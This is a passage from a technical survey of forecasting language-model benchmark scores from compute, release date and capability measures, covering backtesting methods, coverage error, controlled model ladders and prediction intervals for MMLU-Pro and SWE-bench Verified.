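The average rises by 33 points for each tenfold increase in compute from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, so a forecaster who saw only the averages up to 10^24 FLOP could predict the next one quite well. But the averages don't show which task will improve next, so the forecaster couldn't predict that Task 3 would go from 1% to 50% in one step. That would require data on Task 3 itself, and all its scores up to 10^24 FLOP lie on the flat lower end of its curve, where a short test can't distinguish 1% from zero.

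## Testing whether a fit holds for the next generation of models

A curve that fits today's models closely can still mispredict next year's scores, because developers keep changing how they train. Researchers check for this with a backtest. They fit the curve only to models released before a cutoff date, then compare its predictions for later models with their actual scores.

### How to run a backtest

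1. Sort the models by release date and divide them into consecutive periods.
2. Fit the curve using the earlier models only.
3. Enter the compute of each model from the next period and record the predicted score.
4. Measure the error of these predictions, and the error of a baseline that ignores compute, on the same models.
5. Move the cutoff forward and repeat.

Holding out a random tenth of the models would be an easier test than holding out the newest ones, because the fit would include other versions of the base models in the test set. It would also include models trained with methods that did not exist at the time of the supposed forecast.

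Researchers also have to choose how much past data to fit on. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models into four groups of about equal size. They fitted on the first group and tested on the second, then fitted on the first two and tested on the third, and so on. Each fit uses all the earlier models, but the first has only nine or ten. Zhang and colleagues, who had thousands of models, fitted on a single period and tested on the next. Their curve adapts faster when methods change, because older models drop out of the fit.

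A fit's error is hard to judge without a baseline. If all the new models score between 35% and 45%, a fit that is typically off by four points does worse than guessing 40% every time, which would typically be off by about three. Zhang and colleagues use a constant score as their baseline, and the sigmoid's loss on later models was 21% lower. Release date is a tougher baseline, since scores rise over time for reasons other than compute.

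### How later information gets into the fit

A backtest overstates accuracy if the forecaster uses information that wasn't available at the cutoff. Capability scores are a common source of this leakage. Suppose a researcher averages six benchmarks into a capability score and uses it to predict MMLU-Pro, which is one of the six. If a model does 12 points better on MMLU-Pro than expected, its capability score rises by 2 points, and the prediction moves towards the actual score.

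Principal component weights can also leak information from later models. The weights depend on which benchmarks vary most among the models, so adding later models changes the capability scores of earlier ones. Pimpale and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving out the target benchmark and recalculating the weights at each cutoff from past data only. Elo ratings are harder to correct because they are relative to the other models in the pool, and a rating taken from today's table reflects votes on models released after the cutoff.

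Even a clean capability score may not give a true forecast, because calculating it for a later model requires testing that model on the other benchmarks, which is possible only after training. Pimpale and colleagues therefore separately tested the whole chain, predicting capability from compute or release date and then the benchmark score from capability.

A frontier defined by compute also needs recalculating at each cutoff. OpenChat 3.5 keeps Llama 2 70B Chat off the frontier because it scored higher on MMLU-Pro with a tenth of the compute, but it came out months later, so a forecaster working in the summer of 2023 could not have known about it. Choosing the test models by frontier membership causes a related problem, because membership depends on the score being predicted. The measured error applies to models that turn out to be record holders, and a developer can't know in advance whether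 a planned model will be one.

Researchers can also leak information by choosing the settings of a fit based on its results on later models. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues chose their smoothing parameter and penalty again by randomly splitting each period in half, without using data from the next period. The errors on later models barely changed.

### Three tests with few new base models

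Zhang and colleagues used four leaderboard periods, which give three pairs of fitting and testing periods. The table covers only base models with at least ten versions in the testing period. The last column gives the share of those versions whose base model also had at least ten versions in the fitting period.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Versions of common base models in the test | Share with a base model common in both periods |
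|---|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2024 | July to September 2024 | 357 | 57% |
| July to September 2024 | October to December 2024 | 786 | 59% |
| October to December 2024 | January to March 2025 | 1,115 | 89% |

In the last test, nearly nine in ten models were new versions of base models that already had many versions in the fit. The tests therefore mostly show whether post-training improved within about three months, and they provide much less evidence about whether new base models follow the old curve.

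Zhang and colleagues don't test extrapolation, because they evaluate each curve only where the compute ranges of the two periods overlap. If a curve passes, a developer has evidence that it will still hold next quarter for models in that compute range.

Researchers can test extrapolation by splitting the models by compute instead of date. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) does this for pass rates, the chance that a model solves a problem within a given number of attempts. It fits a curve to models trained with less compute, extrapolates to the one trained with the most, and repeats this with different compute limits for the fit. The error fell as the fit included larger models, then levelled off. Forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the error grew and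 the fitted constants became unreliable. The result covers one benchmark and one set of models, so the factor of 100 may not apply to a pooled fit.

### Coverage error

About 98% of models should score at or below Zhang and colleagues' curve. The coverage error is the actual share minus 98%. If 95 of 100 later models score at or below the curve, the error is −3 percentage points. A negative error means too many models scored above the curve. The researchers calculate the error separately for five to eight ranges of compute, so that an error among large models can't cancel out an opposite error among small models.

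The table shows the average over these ranges for each test, calculated from the published values, and the worst single range.

| Benchmark | July to September 2024 | October to December 2024 | January to March 2025 | Worst range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | +2.0 | +1.9 | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| BBH | +1.6 | +1.6 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| MUSR | +1.8 | +1.3 | +1.2 | −1.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.9 | +0.8 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
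| IFEval | −4.0 | −1.0 | +1.9 | −11.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −15.5 |

On the first four benchmarks, the share of later models that beat the old curve was rarely higher than intended. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the curves are stable over time for most tasks, with mathematics as the notable exception.

The IFEval curve failed badly at first. In the worst range (roughly 7 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP), 13.5% of models scored above the curve, rather than the expected 2%. By the last test, no model scored above it in seven of the eight ranges. Developers may have found most of the easy gains in instruction following during 2024.

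On MATH Level 5, the average error is negative in all three tests. The worst miss came in the last test, between about 2.9 × 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, where 17.5% of models scored above the curve. Part of this came from a poor initial fit, since 6.5% of the models in the fitting period also scored above the curve in that range, but the other 11 percentage points arose within three months.

Post-training is the most likely cause. Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B both fall in this narrow range if Alibaba trained each on as many tokens as the 72-billion-parameter model of the same generation. Together, the two models had 83 versions in the fitting period and 213 in the testing period. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and other developers soon trained small models on its worked solutions, which could have raised mathematics scores quickly.

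A forecaster can't tell the cause from a negative coverage error alone, though. Too many models will also beat the curve if stronger developers start submitting models, or if test questions leak into the training data. Zhang and colleagues treat a systematic miss as a signal to refit. If the curve is correct, six or more of 100 independent models would beat it only about 1.5% of the time. Versions of one base model aren't independent, so a cautious forecaster would wait until several base models exceed the curve before refitting.

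Stability also depends on the benchmark's age. On the leaderboard's earlier version, the best scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose sharply between the first two periods, and all six benchmarks had levelled off by the third. Extra compute then made little or no difference on any of them except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tests were too old or that their questions had leaked. A curve fitted in the third period might well have predicted the fourth period's scores, but only because they had little room left to rise.

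### Why coverage hides curves that are too high

With a 98% target, the coverage error can't exceed +2 points, however far the curve lies above the models, but it can be much larger in the other direction. The table shows this for invented models with the same compute, whose scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The correct 98th percentile is 50.5%.

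| Height of the curve | Models above it | Coverage error | Pinball loss (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15.9% | −13.9 | 10.3 |
| 45% | 6.7% | −4.7 | 5.9 |
| 50.5% | 2.0% | 0 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 0.1% | +1.9 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 0% | +2.0 | 12.0 |

A curve at 90% has a lower coverage error than a curve at 45%, but it is useless as a guide to what developers can achieve.

The three tests give 108 coverage errors, one for each benchmark and compute range. Of these, 59 are exactly +2.0, which means no later model scored above the curve. Some of these would occur even with a perfect curve, because the chance that no model lies above it is 55% with 30 models and 13% with 100. But in 77 of the 108 groups used for fitting, no model scored above the curve either, so many of the curves were probably too high from the start.

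A curve fitted too high can hide real progress. If it lies three points above the true 98th percentile, that percentile can rise by three points before the coverage error turns negative. The clearest case is GPQA, where almost no model lay above the curve in the fitting periods and none did in 16 of the 18 test groups. The curve's good record on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that the attainable score stayed the same.

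The pinball loss partly makes up for this weakness. Each point by which the curve is too high adds about 0.0002 to the average loss, so a curve 10 points too high adds about 0.002, or two fifths of the sigmoid's average loss on later models. The sigmoid's average loss is 0.0013 lower than the constant baseline's, which is about the reduction that would come from lowering the curve by 6.5 points if no more models scored above it.

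But in the invented example, a curve 9.5 points too high has about the same loss as one only 5.5 points too low. The loss also doesn't show the direction of the error. Most of it comes from the spread of the models' scores, since even the correct curve has a loss of 4.8. Zhang and colleagues also score later models with the same smoothed loss they used for fitting, which doesn't penalize the upward shift that the smoothing causes.

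Fitting a second curve to the later models and reporting its vertical distance from the first at the same compute would show the size and direction of the change. Zhang and colleagues draw both curves but don't publish the distances. Repeating the test with a 90% target would also help, because the error could then reach +10.

### Models released after the leaderboard closed

Zhang and colleagues also checked their fits against the Proteus-2K models, which never appeared on the leaderboard. Some came out while the leaderboard was still running, which helps show whether its entries were typical of open models. Others came out between its closure in March 2025 and the end of that year. The team compared these later models with the curve from January to March 2025, so this check looks up to nine months ahead instead of three.

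The study splits the later releases into versions of base models already on the leaderboard and versions of new ones. The new families include Qwen3, GPT-OSS, Gemma 3, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron. These families are the closest the study comes to a test on the next generation of base models.

The old curves still lay above the best new scores on every benchmark except MATH Level 5, where several models from new families scored well above the curve. The gains were mainly among high-compute models, with little sign of a general rise among models with less compute.

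Zhang and colleagues call these models outliers, but they estimate that recent 13-billion-parameter models can reach 94%, which suggests a much broader change. A developer who relied on the old curve would have set far too low a target.

The result for the other five benchmarks is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues report it only in graphs and words, without coverage errors, so it is hard to quantify. The check also has the same weakness as before. Of the 1,346 models in their breakdown by base model, about 27 should lie above a correct curve on each benchmark. If the old curves really lay above nearly all the models, they were too high for this group, so the check can rule out a large rise in attainable scores but not a small one.

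Most of the 1,346 were also new versions of old base models. At least 1,051 used bases released before the leaderboard closed, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2. Only 171 are listed under the newer bases Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 1B or SmolLM3, and the other 124 have no named base. The separate file of 565 models on newer bases suggests that the full test of new families was larger. Coverage errors for that file alone, broken down by benchmark and compute range, would show most directly whether the curves hold for a new generation.

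## Predicting the scores of newer and larger models

Zhang and colleagues tested their curves on later models, but only at levels of compute that the fitted data already covered. Forecasters usually want to predict the next leading model's scores, and that model will be newer than every model in the fit and often larger too.

### Compute or release date

Pimpale and colleagues backtested 38 open models on the six leaderboard benchmarks, using the three expanding windows described in the previous section. They compared two inputs, scaled compute and release date, and three ways to predict a benchmark score from the input.

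The direct method uses one sigmoid, fitted to frontier models, to predict the benchmark score from the input. The other methods first use a straight line, also fitted to frontier models, to predict a measure of general capability from the input. They then use a sigmoid, fitted to all models, to predict the benchmark score from that measure. The measure is either a capability score (the first principal component of the other benchmarks) or the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena.

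| Models in the test | Route to the score | RMSE from compute | RMSE from release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Direct | 0.102 | 0.146 |
| Frontier models | Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Frontier models | Through a capability score | 0.105 | 0.082 |
| Frontier models | Through Elo ratings | 0.197 | 0.095 |

An RMSE of 0.119 means predictions are typically off by about 12 percentage points. Across all models, compute predicts scores better than release date does. For frontier models, the two predict almost equally well on the direct route, and release date predicts better on both two-step routes.

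Predicting scores from release date is hard in the all-models test because developers release small and large models at the same time. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came out within days of each other in September 2024, and they score 17% and 56% on MMLU-Pro. A curve in release date predicts nearly the same score for both, so it must miss at least one of them by about 20 points. Their compute differs by a factor of 144, so a curve in compute can predict different scores for them.

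The frontier test removes this handicap. When release date is the input, a model is on the frontier only if no earlier model scored higher, which excludes nearly all the small models. The remaining models were trained with increasing amounts of compute over time. On MMLU-Pro, the first is Vicuna 7B, from March 2023, and the last is Qwen2.5-72B, trained with 93 times the compute. Release date therefore reflects growth in compute as well as better methods.

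A curve that predicts scores from compute alone doesn't account for improvements in methods. In January 2024, the best MMLU-Pro score in the data for a model trained with at most 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP was 33%. In April, Microsoft's Phi-3-small scored 45% with that much compute, so a curve fitted to the frontier in January would have underestimated its score. Phi-3-small didn't test the date-based curve, because it was never on the frontier by date. Llama 3 70B had scored 52% a few days earlier.

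The error of 0.197 for compute and Elo ratings is much larger than the others, and one weak model may be partly responsible. Dolly v2 12B has a rating of 822, 183 points below the next-lowest model in the first window. It also has the least compute in that window, so under the rule it is on the frontier by compute. A line through that window's frontier rises by about 180 rating points per tenfold increase in unscaled compute with Dolly and about 80 without it. The steeper line gives ratings that are too high for larger models. Dolly is not on the frontier by date, because Vicuna came out earlier and has a higher rating.

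### How much a few record holders can show

The published data are enough to repeat the direct date-based test for MMLU-Pro by hand. Only nine of the 38 models are on the frontier by date, and five of these fall in the first window, which leaves four to predict. The table shows predictions from a straight line in log-odds, refitted before each new window.

| Model | Release | Models in the fit | Predicted score | Actual score |
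|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B | February 2024 | 5 | 48% | 45% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 6 | 53% | 52% |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 6 | 58% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 8 | 65% | 56% |

All four predictions are too high, the last by nine points. Four models from two developers are too few to show whether this is a systematic bias or chance.

The compute results in the first table also come largely from different models than the date-based results. When models are ranked by unscaled compute, eight or nine of the record holders on MMLU-Pro came out after the first window, and only Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B are also among the four in the date-based test. So the comparison between compute and date for frontier models partly reflects the difference in models. Testing both inputs on the same models, for example every model on at least one of the two frontiers, would remove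 this difference.

Chance alone could explain some of the gaps. The standard error of an RMSE computed from n independent, normally distributed errors is roughly the RMSE divided by √(2n). Suppose each figure rests on 24 independent errors, four for each of the six benchmarks. The standard error is then about 0.012 for date through a capability score (RMSE 0.082) and about 0.015 for compute (RMSE 0.105), and the gap between the two RMSEs is only 1.2 times its own standard error. The real uncertainty is larger, because the errors on all six benchmarks come from the same few models. Only the 0.197 is clearly different from the other results.

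The windows are also short. Pimpale and colleagues say that some last only two months and that they have little evidence about longer periods. Their tables have no baseline that ignores both inputs, such as predicting that the next record will equal the last one. That guess can do well over two months. On MMLU-Pro, it would have been off by 4, 7, 2 and 2 points for the four models in the table, an RMSE of about 4 points, which is slightly better than the fitted line's 5.

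The backtest supports the claim that compute separates models released at the same time much better than release date does. It gives much weaker support for using date to predict the next record, and almost none for predictions a year ahead.

### A dated forecast and its outcome

Pimpale and colleagues nevertheless based their own forecasts on release date, because the training compute of most frontier models was secret. They also chose Elo ratings over capability scores, because Chatbot Arena rates nearly every leading model, while scores on a common set of benchmarks are often missing. In early 2025, they used this method to predict how well AI agents would do in January 2026.

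The researchers' main target was SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. An agent's score on it depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, edit files and try again. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use that model.

They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026. From a fit to their own tests of 17 models, they predicted 54% for agents with their simple scaffold. After adding results from public leaderboards, they predicted 87% for the best agents, although the paper's list of contributions gives 85%.

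The best agents came close to the forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified but probably fell short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and a chart in its *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) shows the model ahead of other frontier models on the benchmark. *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 80.9% SWE-bench, 30-Min Autonomy* (Cross, 2026), a news report, gives the model's score as 80.9% and calls it the first above 80%. To meet the forecast, another agent would have had to score about six points higher in the following weeks.

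The forecast was still much better than assuming no progress from 62.2%, which would have missed by about 19 points instead of six. In log-odds, the forecast implied a rise of 1.40, while the actual rise, to 80.9%, was 0.95, or about two thirds as much. The researchers had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the growing use of compute while a model answers, but the forecast seems to have been too high.

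SWE-bench Verified scores are also a poor measure of skill at the top of the scale. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports flawed tests and leaks of benchmark material into training data. OpenAI describes some of the tests as too narrow. Such tests can reject correct solutions, which lowers the highest score an honest agent can reach, while leaks raise scores. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100% for this benchmark, so their sigmoid could keep rising past the real limit.

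A single outcome is also weak evidence of how reliable the method is. The researchers expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027, so a score of 80.9% in November 2025 is well within their forecast. On RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on machine learning research tasks, they had scores for only eight models. Their range for matching the experts, August 2025 to May 2033, is so wide that it is hard to prove wrong and of little use for planning.

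This forecast also doesn't test compute as a predictor, because compute never entered it.

### Held-out larger models

To test whether their curves could predict the scores of larger models, Ruan and colleagues fitted them to the 47 of their 77 base models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), then predicted the scores of the other 30. They compared predictions from training compute alone with predictions from the three capability scores they had calculated from standard benchmarks.

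The researchers chose four tasks that earlier work had called "emergent", meaning that small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. Extrapolation is hard for these tasks because most models in the fit are on the flat part of the curve. For the two arithmetic tasks, the usual limit left too many models with nearly perfect scores in the fit, so they cut it to a quarter. They also removed GSM8K from the benchmarks behind the capability scores, since it may contain the same kind of arithmetic.

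The researchers report mean squared errors. The table gives their square roots, in percentage points.

| Task | Typical error from compute | Typical error from capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

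Predicting from capability scores instead of compute cuts the typical error by a factor of about two to three and a half. Ruan and colleagues attribute compute's weaker predictions to differences between model families, since the same FLOP count produces very different ability under different training recipes. In a pooled fit, these differences act like errors in the compute figures and flatten the curve. On three-digit subtraction, the curve based on capability scores is more than twice as steep as the one based on compute. A fit that is too flat predicts worst where the real curve rises fastest, which is where scores on an emergent task jump.

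The researchers also tested whether their method only happened to suit the models they had. They published the fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 models that had come out since, including Llama 3.1-405B, which used about 450 times as much compute as Llama 2 7B. They report that the formulas based on capability scores extrapolated accurately to these models. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary backtest, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that hadn't come out yet.

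Capability scores can also be used when compute is secret. On AgentBench, a collection of tasks for AI agents, the researchers fitted the curve to weaker models and predicted the overall scores of the strongest ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, whose compute was unknown. The typical error was about 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, a similar collection, they held out only GPT-4, and their prediction was about six points off.

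However, capability scores exist only for trained models, so they can save the cost of an expensive evaluation but can't be used on their own to predict what a planned training run will achieve. To do that, a developer would first have to predict the capability scores from compute, which brings back the differences between model families. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, predicting from compute through a capability score gave an error of 0.105, not much better than the 0.119 for compute alone.

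### How far controlled fits can reach

When one team trains models of every size with the same recipe, the differences between developers disappear, and the remaining error comes from extrapolating the curve.

In the Apple experiment, where predictions for runs up to 6.7 times larger were off by about two points, Krajewski and colleagues used this formula for a chance-corrected score Q:

−ln Q = A / C^α

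where A and α are positive constants for each benchmark. The errors ranged from half a point on SciQ to 5.6 points on GSM8K. The fits used only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because weaker ones were too noisy.

The researchers also compared this direct fit with two-step methods that first predict a loss from compute and then predict the score from the loss. The direct fit had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for the two-step methods. They attribute the larger errors to the second step amplifying errors from the first.

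This seems to contradict the pooled results, where an intermediate measure usually helped. The likely reason is that, in a pooled dataset, a capability score captures differences between developers that compute can't. Models trained with a single recipe have no such differences, so the extra step only adds error.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, extrapolated much further. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and predicted the scores of two models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two target models. The largest ladder run used about 1/80 of the compute of the smaller target and 1/200 of the compute of the larger one.

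A Chinchilla-style formula first predicted each model's loss on the correct answers of a benchmark from its number of parameters and training tokens, and a sigmoid then converted this loss into a score. The last column of the table is an extra calculation that shifts each prediction for the 13-billion-parameter model by the error on the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | 7 billion: predicted | 7 billion: actual | 13 billion: predicted | 13 billion: actual | 13 billion: prediction after the shift |
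|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| SIQA | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 | 50.1 |
| ARC-easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 85.2 |
| ARC-challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 | 63.1 |

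On the first four benchmarks, the predictions for both targets are off by at most 2.1 points. On the other four, the average error is 6.9 points, and for ARC-challenge, a set of hard school science questions, it is more than ten. Bhagia and colleagues found that scores on the badly predicted benchmarks often varied more between neighbouring checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

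The errors for the two targets are very similar on each benchmark, so they come from the extrapolation rather than from chance variation in one model. Shifting the predictions for the 13-billion model by the 7-billion model's errors reduces the average error from 4.2 points to 0.8. A developer can make this correction only after training the 7-billion model, which takes about 40% as much compute as training the larger one. Still, the result shows that adding a single model close to the target can greatly improve predictions from a fit based on far smaller models.

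*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* measured how the error depends on this distance using Pythia, a family of eight models trained on the same data, with checkpoints that span about five orders of magnitude of compute. The target was the largest model at the end of its training, at 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Forecasts of its pass rate on GSM8K were useful when the fit included checkpoints within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute.

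Even then, the error was substantial. For one attempt or 100 attempts per problem, the relative error in −ln(pass rate) levelled off at about 10%. If the true pass rate is 5%, −ln(pass rate) is 3.0, and a 10% error in that value gives a predicted pass rate of 3.7% or 6.7%. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the fit needed checkpoints within a factor of about 30.

Splitting compute into parameters and tokens fit the data more closely but barely improved the forecasts. The largest Pythia model used less than a thousandth of the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. The factor of 100 is best treated as an optimistic limit for a pooled fit, which also has to handle differences between developers.

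### Benchmarks that don't follow a curve

The good results depend partly on which benchmarks the researchers tried to predict. Bhagia and colleagues left out BoolQ and WinoGrande because scores on them didn't rise steadily with model size in the ladder. Wang and colleagues dropped the same two for similar reasons.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at all 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

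The 39% comes from a test of laws that predict scores from pretraining loss, not from compute, so it doesn't carry over directly. Sudden jumps also counted as irregular in that test, although a steep sigmoid has that shape, so a sigmoid fit could describe more than 39% of the tasks after the fact. But it couldn't forecast the jumps reliably, because scores from the flat part of a sigmoid contain little information about where the rise begins.

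Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up their experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in two studies and show three whose trends differ. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, and the studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ scores showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss, but they showed one in the other study, where the range was wider.

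The choice of text used to measure the loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on one collection of text did better relative to their loss when the researchers measured it on web pages, but worse when they measured it on code. Fitting scores against compute avoids this choice because the number of FLOP doesn't depend on a test text, but training data still affects the results. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on web pages, with no collections of code or mathematics, their scores on coding and mathematics tests stayed at chance however much compute they used.

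A benchmark won't necessarily follow a curve just because similar ones do. Lourie and colleagues recommend checking for a predictable trend in each new setting before relying on it. For a new and difficult benchmark, this may not be possible until some models score clearly above chance.

### Missing compute figures

In 2026, the developers of the newest closed models don't publish their training compute, so a forecaster who wants to apply a pooled fit to these models has to use outside estimates, which are uncertain. If a model's compute estimate may be off by a factor of three in either direction, a slope of 0.79 makes the predicted log-odds uncertain by 0.38 either way. For a predicted score of 50%, this gives a range of 41% to 59%, before accounting for scatter around the curve.

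A forecaster also can't assume that each new model used more compute than the last. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 had used half as much, the slope of 0.79 would lower the predicted log-odds by 0.24, from GPT-4.5's corrected MMLU-Pro score of 84.6% to about 81%. A forecaster who assumed the usual growth in compute would have predicted a rise.

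Reasoning training makes scores harder to predict, because pretraining figures leave out the compute it uses. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their predictions to models that predate reasoning training, and warned that it might invalidate those predictions. Until developers report compute for both kinds of training, the effect of reasoning training will appear in the residuals of a pooled fit.

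Release date is always public, so it is the usual fallback when training compute is unknown. But a curve fitted to release dates predicts future scores only if compute and methods keep improving at their past rate. It can't show how much a developer would gain by using ten times more compute, or lose by using half as much.

Training compute can still be used to predict scores for open models whose developers publish parameter and training token counts. The largest such model in the data discussed here is Llama 3.1-405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so predictions for models trained with more compute are extrapolations.

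## Reading a predicted score and its range off the curve

Mertens and colleagues fitted a regression to 809 models. It can predict the MMLU-Pro score of a Meta model trained with 10^25 FLOP and released between July 2024 and March 2025, the last period in their data.

### From compute to a score

The prediction adds up the constant, the compute term, the effect of the last period and Meta's effect:

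ln(p / (1 − p)) = −21.10 + 0.789·log10 C + 0.692 + 0.535

The three fixed numbers add up to −19.873. At 10^25 FLOP, log10 C is 25, so the log-odds are 19.725 − 19.873, or −0.148, which corresponds to a predicted score of 46.3%.

This score is corrected for guessing at a rate of 10%, so the raw score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.463, or 51.7%.

| Compute (FLOP) | Log-odds | Corrected score | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
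| 10^24 | −0.937 | 28.2% | 35.3% |
| 10^25 | −0.148 | 46.3% | 51.7% |
| 10^26 | 0.641 | 65.5% | 68.9% |

The 10% guessing rate is a convention. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the leaderboard user ekurtic pointed out that only 83% of the questions have ten options, while the rest have three to nine. Hugging Face agreed but kept the 10% for consistency. If the other questions have six options on average, guessing earns about 11%, so a model that guesses every answer gets a corrected score of about 1% instead of zero. Converting back to raw scores still works if it uses the same 10%. Mertens and colleagues don't state their guessing rate, but most of their scores come from Hugging Face's leaderboard.

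Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, released in July 2024, was trained with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The curve predicts a raw score of 33% for that much compute, and the model scored 38%. This comparison only checks the arithmetic, because the model was on the leaderboard and may be one of the 809 used to fit the curve.

For a model released in 2026, the forecaster has to guess the period effect. Using 0.692 assumes that methods haven't improved since March 2025. The regression also leaves out reasoning models, so it can't predict what reasoning training would add.

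### The range for a single model

The predicted score of 46.3% is for a typical model, and individual models vary widely around it. Among the major developers' models, the one at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th, which is equivalent to a difference of 1.27 in log-odds.

If the scatter is symmetric, half of the gap lies on each side of the prediction. At 10^25 FLOP, the middle 80% of models then have log-odds between −0.784 and 0.488, which correspond to corrected scores of 31% to 62% and raw scores of 38% to 66%. If two thirds of the gap lay below the prediction instead, the corrected range would be 27% to 57%.

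The scatter also gives the chance that a model reaches a particular score. If the scatter follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is 0.636/1.28, or about 0.50 in log-odds. A corrected score of 60% has log-odds of 0.405, which is 1.1 standard deviations above the prediction, so about one model in eight would reach it.

On the same bell curve, the 98th percentile is 1.02 above the prediction. At 10^24 FLOP, this is a raw score of 57%, close to the 56.3% on Zhang and colleagues' upper-quantile curve. The match is partly luck, because the same calculation gives 45% for a small developer and 75% for Microsoft.

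### Adding the uncertainty in the coefficients

The coefficients are also estimates, and their published standard errors are easy to misuse. The constant has a standard error of 4.216 and the slope 0.192. At 10^25 FLOP, the slope's error is multiplied by 25, giving 4.8. Combining the two errors as if they were independent gives a standard error of 6.4 in log-odds, which would put the predicted score anywhere between 0% and 100%.

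The errors in the slope and the constant largely cancel out, because the line has to pass through the middle of the data, so a steeper slope always comes with a lower constant. A rough way to allow for this is to hold the prediction fixed at a level of compute typical of the developer's models and let only the slope vary. For Meta, 10^24 FLOP is a reasonable choice, since its models run from 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Llama 2 7B to 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1-405B.

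Uncertainty in the slope adds a standard error of 0.192 one step away, at 10^25 FLOP, and 0.384 two steps away. The last column of the table combines this error with the scatter between models by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Compute (FLOP) | Predicted corrected score | Middle 80%, scatter only | Middle 80%, scatter and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 28% | 17% to 43% | 17% to 43% |
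| 10^25 | 46% | 31% to 62% | 30% to 63% |
| 10^26 | 65.5% | 50% to 78% | 46% to 81% |
| 10^27 | 81% | 69% to 89% | 61% to 92% |

Near the data, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the scatter between models. More data would make the slope estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this scatter, so a fit to 10,000 models would still give almost the same range at 10^25 FLOP. Uncertainty in the slope matters more farther from the data. The ranges in the last column are all slightly too narrow, because they treat the prediction at 10^24 FLOP as exact.

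A better method is a bootstrap. Each refit to a random sample of the data estimates the slope and constant together, so nobody has to guess which point on the line to hold fixed. Pimpale and colleagues used 10,000 such samples to get their forecast ranges. Mertens and colleagues have published their data and code, so a forecaster could do the same for MMLU-Pro, sampling all of a developer's models together and then adding a random residual to each prediction.

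Some newer methods of predicting scores produce ranges directly. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 95% prediction intervals, based on both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard and four underlying abilities. The researchers withheld ten models, including Qwen2-72B and Llama 3 70B, and all models of the same size derived from them. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores. However, smaller members of each family stayed in the fit, so the test covers only larger models from known families. A new developer's first model would be harder to predict. The width of the intervals also varied a lot between benchmarks, and a wide interval is less useful even if it contains the actual score.

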